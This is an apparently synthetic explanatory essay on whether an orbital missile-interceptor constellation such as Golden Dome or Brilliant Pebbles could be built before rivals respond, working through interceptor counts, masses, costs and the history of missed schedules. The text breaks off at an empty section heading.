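# Could an orbital missile shield be built faster than rivals could respond?

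## What is a disarming orbital architecture, and why would its building time matter?

An orbital missile shield is a proposed defence against nuclear missiles that would place weapons on satellites. Each satellite would carry a small rocket-propelled vehicle. When a rival launched a missile, the nearest vehicles would leave orbit and destroy it by colliding with it. Engineers call such a satellite a space-based interceptor, or SBI. A constellation is a set of satellites whose orbits always keep some of them over the places that matter.

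The US Air Force began a programme to develop orbital interceptors in 1961, and President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s led to a design called Brilliant Pebbles. Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, think the United States is considering more or less the same design again under Golden Dome, the missile-defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. No country has yet deployed interceptors in orbit.

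An orbital architecture is the whole working system of launch-detecting satellites, interceptors, and the network that connects them. It would be disarming if it left a rival with no usable means of nuclear retaliation, either by itself or combined with an attack on the rival's missiles on the ground. Building one would take time, and the rival could use that time to react.

### Second-strike capability

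A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating nuclear strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the US National Security Council, called this capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*.

If one state destroyed most of another's missiles in a surprise attack, but the remaining few could still burn the attacker's largest cities, the attack would be suicidal and a sane leader would not order it. The threatened state also has less reason to fire early in a crisis, since it can wait and still retaliate. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, uses "strategic stability" to mean a relationship in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to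 build more of them.

Nuclear retaliation can deter an attack even if very little of an arsenal survives. Sam Winter-Levy, Lalwani's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and the two of them reckon that 5% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do vast damage to the United States. The threat of retaliation also protects a state in ordinary politics. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot push Russia very far on anything Russia considers vital. A state that could prevent a rival's retaliation would escape that limit and might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

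Nuclear states protect their ability to retaliate by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks, burying them in hardened silos, and standing ready to launch on warning of an attack. A shield in orbit would threaten missiles after launch, when these precautions no longer protect them.

### A missile's flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 35 minutes to travel 10,000 km, according to Wright's *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026). Its motors burn only during the boost phase, a small part of that time. American and Russian solid-fuel missiles finish boosting in about three minutes, at an altitude of roughly 200 km, and older liquid-fuel missiles such as North Korea's Hwasong-15 take four to five minutes.

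The missile then releases its warheads. A missile with several warheads for separate targets usually carries them on a small final stage, the post-boost vehicle or "bus", which releases them one at a time, manoeuvring briefly between releases. The full sequence has typically lasted up to several minutes, but the first objects can separate within 10 to 20 seconds of the main motors stopping. A missile with a single warhead needs no bus.

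The warheads then coast through space for tens of minutes. This phase, called midcourse, gives the defender plenty of time and a target on a predictable path. But in a vacuum a light balloon travels exactly like a heavy warhead, so an attacker can surround each warhead with cheap decoys and leave the defender to guess which objects are real. The existing American system, whose interceptors are based in Alaska and California, works in midcourse, and Wright considers its decoy problem unsolved after decades of effort. At re-entry, the air slows the balloons more than the warheads, which lets the defender tell them apart. But re-entry takes up only about the last minute of flight, and an interceptor that waits for it can defend only the area around its own base.

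Boost-phase defence is attractive because the missile is still one large object with every warhead and decoy on board, and its exhaust is very bright. But the defender has little time. The release time is the time from the missile's launch to the interceptor's firing, during which the defender must see the launch, establish that it is a threat and assign an interceptor. Lair and colleagues take 45 seconds as their slowest case. If a missile burns for 180 seconds, that leaves the interceptor 135 seconds to reach it. An interceptor that flew at 4 km per second throughout would cover 540 km in that time, and a real one would cover less because it has to accelerate first. It must therefore already be close by when the missile rises. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth in about an hour and a half, so nearly all of them are too far away at any given moment, which is why the numbers in orbit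 run into the thousands.

An interceptor that arrives slightly late is nearly as bad as one that misses. Lair and colleagues give the example of the SS-18, a heavy Soviet missile with ten warheads. If an interceptor reached the missile's bus, the stage that releases the warheads, in the last seconds of the release sequence, nine warheads would already be on their way. Even an intercept during boost would probably leave the warheads intact, and they would fall short of their targets, possibly on a third country.

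### The parts of the architecture

The sensors come first. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and others in lower orbits follow the missile as it climbs. The United States is already paying for both kinds. The 2026 appropriations bill included roughly $1.4 billion for a new generation of warning satellites and $1.7 billion for tracking satellites in low orbit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*.

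Each interceptor satellite has three parts. A kill vehicle carries the seeker and the small thrusters that steer it into the target. A booster rocket propels the kill vehicle out of orbit. A "lifejacket" supplies power and shelter during the years the interceptor waits in orbit, and stays behind when the booster fires. The booster makes up most of the weight because the interceptor has to reach its target quickly. Using Wright's method, Lair and colleagues estimate that the satellite for a 4 km per second interceptor would weigh 715 kg, including 95 kg for the fuelled kill vehicle and 415 kg for the booster.

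Communications and battle management link these pieces. Within the release time, software must merge readings from many sensors, predict the missile's path, pick an interceptor that can reach it, and send the order. Lair and colleagues also model a release time of 15 seconds, which would require a sensing breakthrough and a highly automated chain of command. That would leave practically no time for a human decision, and they warn that such a system might fire on a peaceful space launch.

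An architecture meant to disarm a rival would also need to find the weapons that the rival hides. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes a large constellation of radar satellites that would track truck-mounted launchers and look for the faint surface wakes of submarines. Underwater drones would follow any submarine the satellites found.

### A full salvo, or only the survivors

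How good the shield has to be depends on what it must stop. It might face a full salvo, in which the rival fires everything it has. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* cites a 2025 estimate of 330 Russian ICBMs and 192 submarine-launched missiles, 522 in all. A salvo is harder to stop if many missiles launch together from one place, as they could. China's Hami field has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 km. If a missile launched from every silo at once, the shield would need at least 110 interceptors within reach, or 220 to allow two shots at each missile.

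The other task is to stop only the missiles that survive a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. Pimpale's case depends on this task, because a more thorough strike leaves fewer "leftovers" for the shield to stop. A strike that destroyed 95% of those 522 Russian missiles would leave 26. If five silos at Hami still worked, the shield would need five interceptors overhead instead of 110, and the whole constellation would shrink roughly in proportion.

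It does not shrink indefinitely, though. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, physicists who have long studied missile defence, note in War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that a single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. If one such submarine survived, destroying more silos could not reduce the possible retaliation below that level.

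The smaller shield is useful only if its owner starts a nuclear war, because it could not stop a full attack. It would also fail if the rival detected the incoming warheads and launched before they landed, since a constellation sized for 26 missiles would then face several hundred. Pimpale therefore lists suppressing launch on warning among his requirements for a successful strike, along with destroying the submarines, mobile launchers and silos. Building a shield only for the surviving missiles moves much of the difficulty from orbit to the strike itself, where a mistake could lead to the destruction of the attacker's cities.

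### Two clocks

Whichever task the builder chooses, the rival can respond, for instance with more warheads, faster missiles, better decoys or weapons against the satellites. Build-out time runs from the decision to build until the constellation can do its stated task. Response time runs from the first recognisable sign of the build-out until the rival has a working counter. The builder succeeds only if the constellation is ready before the counter is.

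If the rival notices on the first day, the build-out time must simply be shorter than the response time. Any delay in noticing helps the builder. Writing B for the build-out time, N for the time before the rival notices and R for the response time, the condition is

B < N + R.

In a hypothetical case, a shield takes eight years to build and a rival notices after two. If the rival needs five years to respond, its countermeasure is ready in year seven, before the shield is finished, and the shield never works as planned. If the rival needs seven years, the countermeasure arrives in year nine, and the rival's deterrent is in doubt for one year.

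A state could not make up for building slowly by building for longer, because the satellites wear out. Lair and colleagues expect interceptors in low orbit to last about five years, as SpaceX's Starlink communications satellites do, so a fifth of the constellation needs replacing every year. A state that launched 1,000 interceptors a year would never have more than about 5,000 in orbit. A slow builder might therefore never reach the required number, even if its rival did nothing.

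Winter-Levy similarly described the contest as one between how fast AI progress turns into military advantage and how fast threatened states adapt. He expects dangerous windows of vulnerability where states adapt more slowly.

The best-known claim that AI could open such a window comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, he argued that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be enough to eliminate a nuclear deterrent pre-emptively, and that robot factories might produce thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Pimpale makes the narrower and more testable claim that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, enough to make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. Neither compares an estimated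 build-out time with an estimated response time, which is necessary to judge whether a shield could be built before rivals respond.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that a country building an orbital missile shield would outpace its rivals' response. Decoys cost less than interceptors, nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target, and a massive missile-defence build-out would be visible, unlike better intelligence software. They grant, however, that very fast AI progress could leave rivals too little time to respond.

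### What Golden Dome is for

Among funded projects, Golden Dome comes closest to a disarming orbital architecture. Its director, General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force, calls it a "system of systems" in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026). It joins existing radars and interceptors on land and at sea to new ones in orbit, at an estimated cost of $185 billion through 2035. The orbital interceptors are still prototypes, with flight tests due to begin in 2027.

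US officials do not present Golden Dome as a means of disarming anyone. Trump's January 2025 order aimed to defend the country against any foreign aerial attack, including attacks by "peer" adversaries, and to guarantee its second-strike capability. At a hearing in April 2026, Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary of defense for space policy, gave a shorter list: accidental, unauthorised, rogue, decapitation and coercive attacks. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), also records Guetlein assuring senators that the system would protect the entire homeland.

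The aims became more modest again on 17 September, when Guetlein said the stage due in 2028 would concentrate on "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", as reported in the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation strike is a surprise attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut them off before they can order retaliation. Stopping one, or a small North Korean salvo, is a far smaller job than the one in Trump's order. Reports of the speech list technologies for the stage due in 2035, including directed-energy weapons, but do not give the size of attack it should be able to stop.

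Russian and Chinese planners have reasons to consider more than the shield's declared purpose. Lamb and Grego describe a limited coercive strike as about a dozen missiles with 60 warheads, and they group it with "ragged retaliation", the disorganised response of a force that has already been hit. A shield built to stop one would offer some defence against the other. Guetlein also told the senators that the system would include "left-of-launch" measures, which act against missiles before they take off. When Senator Angus King asked why deterrence no longer sufficed, Berkowitz rejected the view that stability can rest on American vulnerability to retaliation and noted that Russia and China have long built defences of their own.

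This means that a rival cannot infer the system's eventual size from its stated purpose, though it does not show a hidden plan to disarm that rival. Guetlein said in September that his office withholds the architecture from the public to avoid giving "the adversary a heads up", according to MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational*.

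## How many interceptors would have to be in orbit?

The time needed to build a shield depends first on its size. Most interceptors are out of reach of a launch at any given moment, so engineers use the absentee ratio, the number that must be in orbit for each one within reach. (Some authors use the inverse.) The ratio can be worked out by hand with simple geometry.

### From one interceptor to a constellation

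The interceptor's window T is the burn time minus the release time, and its reach is its speed v × T. With a burn of 190 seconds, a release time of 30 seconds and a speed of 4 km per second, the reach is 640 km.

The missiles are spread over a field of radius r. A satellite a little more than 640 km from the centre can still reach the silos on the near side, so the usual model counts every satellite within vT + r of the centre. This overstates the defender's coverage, because satellites near the edge of that circle cannot reach the silos on the far side.

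No satellite in low orbit can stay above the field. An orbit that climbs to latitude L in the north also goes equally far south, so the constellation spreads over the whole band of the Earth between those two latitudes, and L must be at least the latitude of the northernmost missile. If E is the Earth's radius (6,378 km), the band has an area of 4πE² sin L. The circle around the field has an area of π(vT + r)². Dividing the band by the circle gives the absentee ratio A:

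A = 4E² sin L ÷ (vT + r)²

If n missiles rise together and each needs one interceptor, the number of satellites S is

S = n × A.

Lair and colleagues take this method from the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who used it in 1990 to argue for Brilliant Pebbles. Canavan and Teller reported that their approximation for the band agreed with near-exact solutions to within 10 to 20%.

Twice as many missiles require twice as many satellites, but halving the reach requires four times as many, because the number of satellites varies with the inverse square of the reach. A few seconds of burn time or release time can therefore change the number of satellites needed more than dozens of missiles would.

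### North Korea and Hami

Lair and colleagues start with a North Korean base, disguised as a golf course, that could house four mobile launchers. They assume missiles that burn for only 100 seconds, a release time of 30 seconds and interceptors that fly at 4 km per second, which gives a window of 70 seconds and a reach of 280 km. The numerator, 4E² sin L, is about 110.8 million square km at 42.9 degrees north, and the square of the reach is about 78,500 square km. Dividing the numerator by the square of the reach gives 1,411 satellites per missile, or 5,646 for four missiles.

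North Korea has no missile that burns so fast, and Lair and colleagues chose the figure to show how much burn time matters. North Korea's solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for about 170 seconds, by some accounts that Wright cites. With that burn time, the ratio falls to about 350, and defending against the same four launchers would take about 1,400 satellites.

China's Hami field has many more missiles, but they probably burn for longer. Lair and colleagues estimate 190 seconds, based on typical solid-fuel missiles, because nobody has published data on a full burn of the type they expect in the silos. That leaves a window of 160 seconds, and adding the field's 25 km radius brings the circle's radius to 665 km. The ratio is 248, so the 110 silos need 27,319 satellites, and each additional silo would need about 250 more.

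Lair and colleagues base their Chinese case on Hami because it is the densest silo field. China's Yumen field is slightly less dense but has 120 silos to Hami's 110, and the same formula gives about 29,400 satellites for it. The two fields are only about 400 km apart, less than one interceptor's reach, so more than three-fifths of the satellites within reach of Hami are also within reach of Yumen. A satellite that fires at a missile from one field cannot fire at one from the other. If all 230 silos launched together, the builder would need about 41,000 satellites, roughly 50% more than for Hami alone.

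These numbers allow only one interceptor per missile. If each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time, about 22 of the 110 Hami missiles would get through. With two shots at each missile, about four would, assuming one miss doesn't make another more likely. The builder would need three shots per missile, or about 82,000 satellites, to bring the expected number below one. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) says that a defence against nuclear-armed ICBMs gives decisive protection only once it is nearly perfect.

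### What the formula leaves out

The model treats an interceptor as moving at full speed from the instant it fires. Wright assumes that a real one accelerates at 15 times the acceleration of gravity, so it takes 27 seconds to reach 4 km per second and ends up 54 km behind the idealised interceptor. Cutting the reach by 54 km raises the number of satellites needed for North Korea from 5,646 to about 8,700, and the number for Hami to about 32,400. Wright also argues that the interceptor has to strike at least five seconds before burnout, because a missile stopped later could still reach part of the United States. With both corrections, stopping North Korea's four fast missiles takes about 10,500 satellites.

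The formula also gives the average number of satellites within reach, while a defender cares about the minimum. Wright examines 2,000 satellites, each with a reach of 500 km, spaced as evenly as he could arrange them in 20 near-polar orbits. The formula puts about three of them within reach of any launch, but Wright finds places where only one is. An attacker who tracks the satellites would know when and where that happens. A builder who wants a guaranteed minimum might therefore need two or three times the formula's number. The correction matters most for defending against a handful of missiles, because the number of satellites overhead varies proportionally less when it is large.

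The estimates also err in the other direction, because satellites spend more time near the northern and southern limits of their orbits. A missile field close to the edge of the band therefore gets better coverage than the average. A builder concerned with only one field could choose orbits that take advantage of this, but coverage nearer the equator would be thinner. The results are rough and may be wrong by a factor of two, but the differences between the cases are much larger than that.

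### Sizing for the survivors

If ten missiles at Hami survived a disarming strike, intercepting them would take about 2,500 satellites by the formula, or 5,000 with two shots at each missile. The larger constellation would be about half the size of Starlink, which has some 10,500 satellites in orbit.

The requirement would fall further if the ten missiles were not launched together. A satellite in low orbit crosses the circle around Hami in about three minutes. If the missiles were launched ten minutes apart, different interceptors would be in range for each one, so the shield would need only enough satellites to intercept one missile at a time. Disorganised retaliation is much easier to stop than a salvo of the same size, which is the best argument for combining a small shield with a disarming strike. A rival could reduce this advantage by ordering all surviving crews in advance to fire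 at the same minute.

Submarines are harder to defend against. A Russian submarine in the Barents Sea, at 70 degrees north, could launch its 16 missiles nearly together. If they burn for 180 seconds, like a typical solid-fuel ICBM, the ratio is about 425, because the band now covers almost the whole Earth. The shield would need 6,800 satellites, or 13,600 to take two shots at each missile. A constellation sized for ten leftover silo missiles could not stop all 16.

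The table shows these cases, all with interceptors that fly at 4 km per second and a release time of 30 seconds. None of the rows include the corrections for acceleration or gaps.

| Missiles launched together | Burn time | Satellites per missile | One shot each | Two shots each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in North Korea | 100 s | 1,411 | 5,646 | 11,300 |
| 110 at Hami | 190 s | 248 | 27,319 | 54,600 |
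| 230 at Hami and Yumen | 190 s | 179 | 41,200 | 82,400 |
| 10 survivors at Hami | 190 s | 248 | 2,480 | 4,970 |
| 16 from one submarine at 70° N | 180 s | 425 | 6,800 | 13,600 |

### Why published estimates differ

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, published the most detailed official figure. It considered a system that could stop ten ICBMs launched almost at once by a regional adversary such as North Korea, with two shots at each. That requires 20 interceptors within reach at all times. The CBO concluded that this would take 7,800 satellites, as TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reported.

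The formula gives 4,970 satellites for what looks like the same task at Hami. Most of the difference comes from the orbits. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), CBO chose near-polar orbits, which cover Russia and the Arctic as well as China and North Korea. Using the whole Earth as the band in the Hami calculation raises its total from 4,970 to about 7,400. Lair and colleagues infer from their own modelling that CBO assumed a release time of around 15 seconds, which they regard as optimistic. A slower release would require a larger CBO constellation.

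CBO stated that Russia or China could overwhelm its system with the forces they already have. Against all 110 missiles at Hami, for example, the system would have about 20 interceptors.

A 2004 CBO report and a 2012 study by the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, described smaller constellations of 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors, according to Defense News (2025). When CBO revisited the designs in May 2025, it warned that they could cost more because North Korea's missile force had since grown and become more sophisticated, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

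The American Physical Society's older study, from 2003, assumed a baseline interceptor speed of 4 km per second and allowed 45 seconds for release against solid-fuel missiles. The National Research Council assumed the same release time but a speed of 5 km per second. A figure of 1,600 interceptors often circulates as the society's result. *Hubble, bubble, toil, and trouble*, an article by the campaign group Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space, makes this attribution but is weak evidence for the number. The figure is at least of the same order as Wright's 2,000 satellites for a single guaranteed interceptor.

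The society's 2025 study considered one North Korean missile or ten in quick succession. It left out Russia, China and any missile with several warheads. Even so, the study group expected American defences to have low capability against North Korea for the next 15 years.

The largest disagreement is about time. Canavan and Teller allowed 600 seconds from an SS-18's launch to the end of warhead release, and they judged Brilliant Pebbles cost-effective on that basis. Lair and colleagues worked out the missile's actual burn time from the Dnepr, a Russian space rocket built from the SS-18's first two stages, and got 245 to 264 seconds. The effect is easy to calculate for Dombarovsky, a Russian field of 34 silos, with interceptors at 6 km per second and a 30-second release:

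- With 600 seconds, the formula gives 11 satellites per missile.
- With a 245-second burn and a further 100 seconds for the release of warheads, it gives 36.
- If the interceptor has to arrive before the motors stop, it gives 74.

The satellites are the same in each of these lines. Canavan and Teller's optimism rested largely on an interception window that included the time when the missile was releasing its warheads.

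### Why interceptors are heavy

The size of a constellation also depends on the speed of its interceptors, and faster interceptors are heavier. In March 2025 the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton proposed a system called Brilliant Swarms, with up to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kg each, for $25 billion. Wright's analysis mainly tests whether such light satellites could work.

He estimates the kill vehicle's mass part by part. The sensors weigh about 6.6 kg. The thrusters weigh about 14.5 kg, because in the last ten seconds they must push the vehicle sideways at 15 g to hit a missile that is itself accelerating. Guidance, electronics, batteries and a strong frame bring the empty vehicle to about 30 kg. It also needs enough fuel to change its velocity by 2.5 km per second while steering, and the fuel and tanks weigh more than twice as much as the empty vehicle. The total without a booster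 or lifejacket is 95 kg, which is already more than the heaviest complete Brilliant Swarms satellite.

The booster then has to accelerate those 95 kg. A rocket must carry the fuel it will burn later, so its mass grows exponentially with the speed required. Lair and colleagues find that their satellite would weigh 715 kg if built for 4 km per second, 1,835 kg for 6 km per second and 5,420 kg for 8 km per second. Wright assumes the lifejacket's mass is 40% of the interceptor's, so it grows as well.

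Faster interceptors reach farther, so the builder needs fewer of them, but the number falls only with the square of the speed. Against missiles launched from Hami, raising the speed from 4 to 6 km per second cuts the constellation from 27,319 satellites to 12,452 but increases its total mass from about 19,500 tonnes to 22,800. At 8 km per second, the constellation has 7,094 satellites with a total mass of about 38,400 tonnes.

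Booz Allen had planned to place its satellites in groups of five, so that several interceptors could meet a salvo. The groups would be 2,100 km apart along each orbit, and each interceptor would have to reach 950 km to leave no gaps. Wright calculates that if a missile burns for three minutes, an interceptor fired 45 seconds after the missile's launch would need a speed of 9.9 km per second, which means a satellite of nearly 20 tonnes. If commanders took another 30 seconds to decide, no interceptor accelerating at 15 g could arrive in time.

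Spacing the 2,000 satellites evenly reduces the required reach to about 500 km and the mass to 855 kg, or to 2,490 kg if 30 seconds are allowed for a decision. But many places then have only one interceptor overhead. Having five at each position again would take 10,000 satellites.

Wright also considers a 240 kg satellite, three times as heavy as the largest that Booz Allen proposed. If its interceptor were fired with no time allowed for a decision, it could cover a circle with a radius of 150 km. At 45 degrees north, 2,000 evenly spaced satellites would cover 23% of the sky, and closing the gaps would take about 14,000. He concludes that partial coverage amounts to none, since an attacker could track the satellites and launch through a gap. This holds for a rival that can choose when to launch. A force that had lost its tracking stations in a first strike would have to launch without knowing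 where the gaps were, and even 23% coverage would stop some of its missiles.

Booz Allen's representatives told Wright that some details of the design might change. His objection does not depend on those details, because a kill vehicle needs so much fuel to hit a boosting missile that an 80 kg satellite is too light however it is arranged.

### What a constellation would cost

CBO put the average price of an interceptor satellite at $22 million. Buying the constellation and replacing worn-out satellites for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites and cost $723 billion. Operations would add $20 billion, bringing the total to $743 billion, about 60% of the $1.191 trillion that CBO estimated for a full national missile defence. Defense One (2026) reported that the defence would cost $448 billion without the interceptors in orbit.

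Lair and colleagues assumed a much lower price of $1.3 million per interceptor, based on 1991 estimates for Brilliant Pebbles. They call this the extreme low end and unlikely to be achieved. A 715 kg satellite would then cost about $4.3 million in orbit, including launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket at the commercial price of about $4,200 per kg. At $4.3 million each, the satellites in the Hami constellation would cost $118 billion to put up, plus $24 billion a year for replacements. At CBO's $22 million each, they would cost about $600 billion to put up. The higher price looks closer to experience, since the Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor, already costs nearly $30 million and does not have to survive for five years in orbit.

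Lair and colleagues understate the cost of a constellation sized against Sarmat, the heavy Russian missile due to replace the SS-18. They state that a version with two shots per missile would cost about $4 billion up front and $115 million a year to sustain. But they also say that a fifth of the constellation needs replacing every year, which at that price would cost $800 million. Their table of results gives $11.4 billion up front and $2.3 billion a year for 2,646 satellites with one shot per missile, so two shots would cost about $23 billion up front and $4.6 billion a year. The table's figures are the ones to use because they fit the paper's stated prices.

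Even $23 billion would buy only a weak defence, because the calculation allows interceptors to arrive up to 100 seconds after burnout, when many warheads have already left the missile. If the interceptors had to arrive before burnout, the single-shot constellation would grow from 2,646 satellites to about 5,500.

### The case for lighter and faster interceptors

Supporters of orbital interceptors reply that these estimates don't account for improving technology. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Dossier* (2025) argues that the once-abandoned idea may now be viable. Three kinds of improvement could reduce the number of interceptors needed.

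The kill vehicle could be made lighter. Each kilogram removed from it would cut the satellite's mass by much more, because a lighter kill vehicle needs less steering fuel, a smaller booster and a lighter lifejacket. A system meant only for the boost phase could leave out the infrared sensor that finds cold objects after burnout. Wright estimates that this would save about 3 kg, which by his ratios would remove about 70 kg from a 715 kg satellite. That reduction of a tenth is useful but far too small to reach 80 kg. Some supporters would accept cheaper, less reliable interceptors and fire two at each missile. Wright answers that this doubles the number in orbit, so each interceptor would have to cost and weigh half as much to keep the total cost and weight the same. He doubts that this is feasible without a large loss of capability.

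Cheap launch is a stronger argument because it makes an interceptor's weight matter less. In its 2025 letter, CBO found that lower launch prices alone would cut the 20-year cost of the older designs by 30 to 40%, from $264 billion to $161 billion for the cheapest and from $831 billion to $542 billion for the most expensive. Its 2026 estimate already assumes $500 per kg, which CBO thinks new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship could achieve. At that price, launch is less than 5% of the cost of the interceptor layer.

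At $500 per kg, faster interceptors also become the better choice. With the $1.3 million price that Lair and colleagues assume, the Hami constellation would cost about $45 billion with interceptors at 4 km per second and $28 billion at 6 km per second, and the faster version would be less than half the size. This depends on a fast interceptor costing no more to make than a slow one, which Lair and colleagues doubt. Still, a state with very cheap rockets and highly automated factories would have good reason to build fewer, faster and heavier satellites. Its launch capacity would then limit it more than its production capacity.

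Faster decisions would also help. If the release time fell from 30 seconds to 15, the North Korean case would need 3,830 satellites instead of 5,646, and Hami about 23,000 instead of 27,319. Guetlein has called command and control the programme's "secret sauce", and Booz Allen's presenters argued that AI tracking would allow early firing. Wright doubts that firing early would help much, because satellites cannot reliably detect a solid-fuel missile until it has climbed above the clouds, about 30 seconds after launch, and estimating its path takes about 15 seconds more. An interceptor that left earlier would need extra fuel to correct its course, which would make it heavier.

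The Pentagon rejects CBO's figures. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that CBO had to assume the number and type of interceptors (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Guetlein argued that interceptors at CBO's assumed price would miss the programme's affordability targets, and that the department is pressing companies for cheaper designs, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate*. He has not published his own constellation size or unit price. He has told lawmakers that boost-phase interceptors will not go into production if the programme cannot make them affordable.

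## How well have earlier schedules for space-based interceptors held?

The United States has set dates for orbital interceptors several times since the 1980s and has missed every one that has passed. The time needed to build thousands of interceptors includes the years spent developing one that works.

### Phase I and the five-year forecast

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in March 1983 as a research programme. In September 1987 his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, approved a design for an actual defence, Phase I of the Strategic Defense System. It combined orbital interceptors with ground-based ones, several kinds of sensor and a command network. The president was to decide in 1993 whether to deploy it. *The Rise and Fall of Brilliant Pebbles* (Baucom, 2004) gives the fullest account of what followed. Donald Baucom was the missile-defence agency's historian and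 worked from its internal memos.

The original Phase I design put ten interceptors in each large "garage" satellite, so one Soviet anti-satellite weapon could have destroyed ten interceptors. By April 1988 the estimated cost of Phase I had also risen from $40–60 billion to $75–100 billion. Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, proposed a replacement called Brilliant Pebbles, in which each interceptor would orbit separately with its own sensors and computer. Wood expected to use mostly commercial electronics and thought mass production could bring the price down to $100,000 each. He considered about 7,000 interceptors a reasonable number. Military Periscope, a reference service on weapons, puts the planned constellation at about 4,600.

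In February 1989 Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, who had just retired as head of the SDI office, recommended testing the concept within two years. He believed an aggressive programme could be ready for initial deployment within five years, by early 1994, for less than $25 billion.

His successor, Lieutenant General George Monahan, spent much of 1989 having the idea reviewed. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, and the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found no obvious technical obstacle that would stop it. But JASON warned that commercial electronics might not survive the radiation from nuclear explosions and that Soviet countermeasures were a serious threat. A cost review found that replacing the garages with Pebbles would cut the price of Phase I from $69 billion to $55 billion. The Pentagon cancelled the December meeting at which Monahan had hoped to win formal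 approval, and he went ahead early in 1990 on the authority of a lower-ranking official.

The change made the 1993 decision date harder to meet. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the schedule in July 1990. GAO's *Strategic Defense System* (1990) found that the SDI office would not have tested the integrated system by 1993. GAO also thought that an informed decision to deploy would need a stable design, enough testing and a minimum level of funding, and that the programme was "highly unlikely" to have any of them. A large part of the reason was that Brilliant Pebbles had removed or changed the need for other parts of the 1988 design, so engineers had to rework the whole system.

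The schedule for the Pebbles relied on overlapping work. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1991) pointed out that Livermore was testing whether the concept worked while the SDI office prepared to pay contractors to improve it. This overlap saves time if the tests go well, but if they reveal a flaw, the contractors have spent their time improving the wrong design.

### A smaller mission and two lost flights

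The Soviet threat was receding while these tests were being prepared. In a March 1990 review for the Pentagon, Ambassador Henry Cooper argued that the programme should prepare for accidental launches and small attacks instead of a massive Soviet one. President George H. W. Bush adopted the idea in January 1991 as Global Protection Against Limited Strikes. Cooper, who by then ran the SDI office, kept Brilliant Pebbles at its centre. The smaller task might have been quicker to complete, but it required another redesign. GAO's *Implications of SDIO's Changing Ballistic Missile Defense Architecture* blamed changing missions and an unstable design for confusion and costly rework.

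The flight tests did not go well either. On 25 August 1990 a rocket took off from Wallops Island, Virginia, carrying a Pebble's sensors, processor and steering system. An explosive bolt fired too early and bent the protective nose covering, which pulled out the telemetry package and cut off the data 81 seconds into the flight. The third test, on 22 October 1992, was meant to send a 30 kg vehicle past a burning target at a distance of ten metres. Pieces began falling off the booster after 17 seconds, and safety officers destroyed it at 55 seconds. Engineers later suspected a failed nozzle. Both faults lay outside the interceptor, but neither flight demonstrated that it worked.

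Congress had meanwhile turned against the programme. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States one ground-based site with 100 interceptors and forbade interceptors in space. The Missile Defense Act of 1991 set a target of 1996 for a site that complied with the treaty. It left Brilliant Pebbles out of the initial plan but continued to fund research on it. In April 1992 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, accused Cooper of spending on Brilliant Pebbles at the expense of the site. Cooper answered that the site could never really have been ready by 1996. He then cut $2 billion from the planned spending on orbital interceptors, which delayed Brilliant Pebbles by 30 months.

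Nunn was not satisfied, and told the Senate in August that nobody would need Brilliant Pebbles until after 2005. The next defence act provided $300 million for orbital interceptors, down from $465 million. In December 1992 the SDI office handed Brilliant Pebbles to the Air Force, which was to run it only as a technology demonstration. The Clinton administration cut its budget again, renamed it, and on 1 December 1993 ordered all work to stop.

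In his last forecast, in January 1993, Cooper said that orbital interceptors could add significantly to American defences within 15 years, or by 2008 at the latest. Over the previous four years, the programme's expected date had slipped by as much as 14 years.

### The test bed and NFIRE

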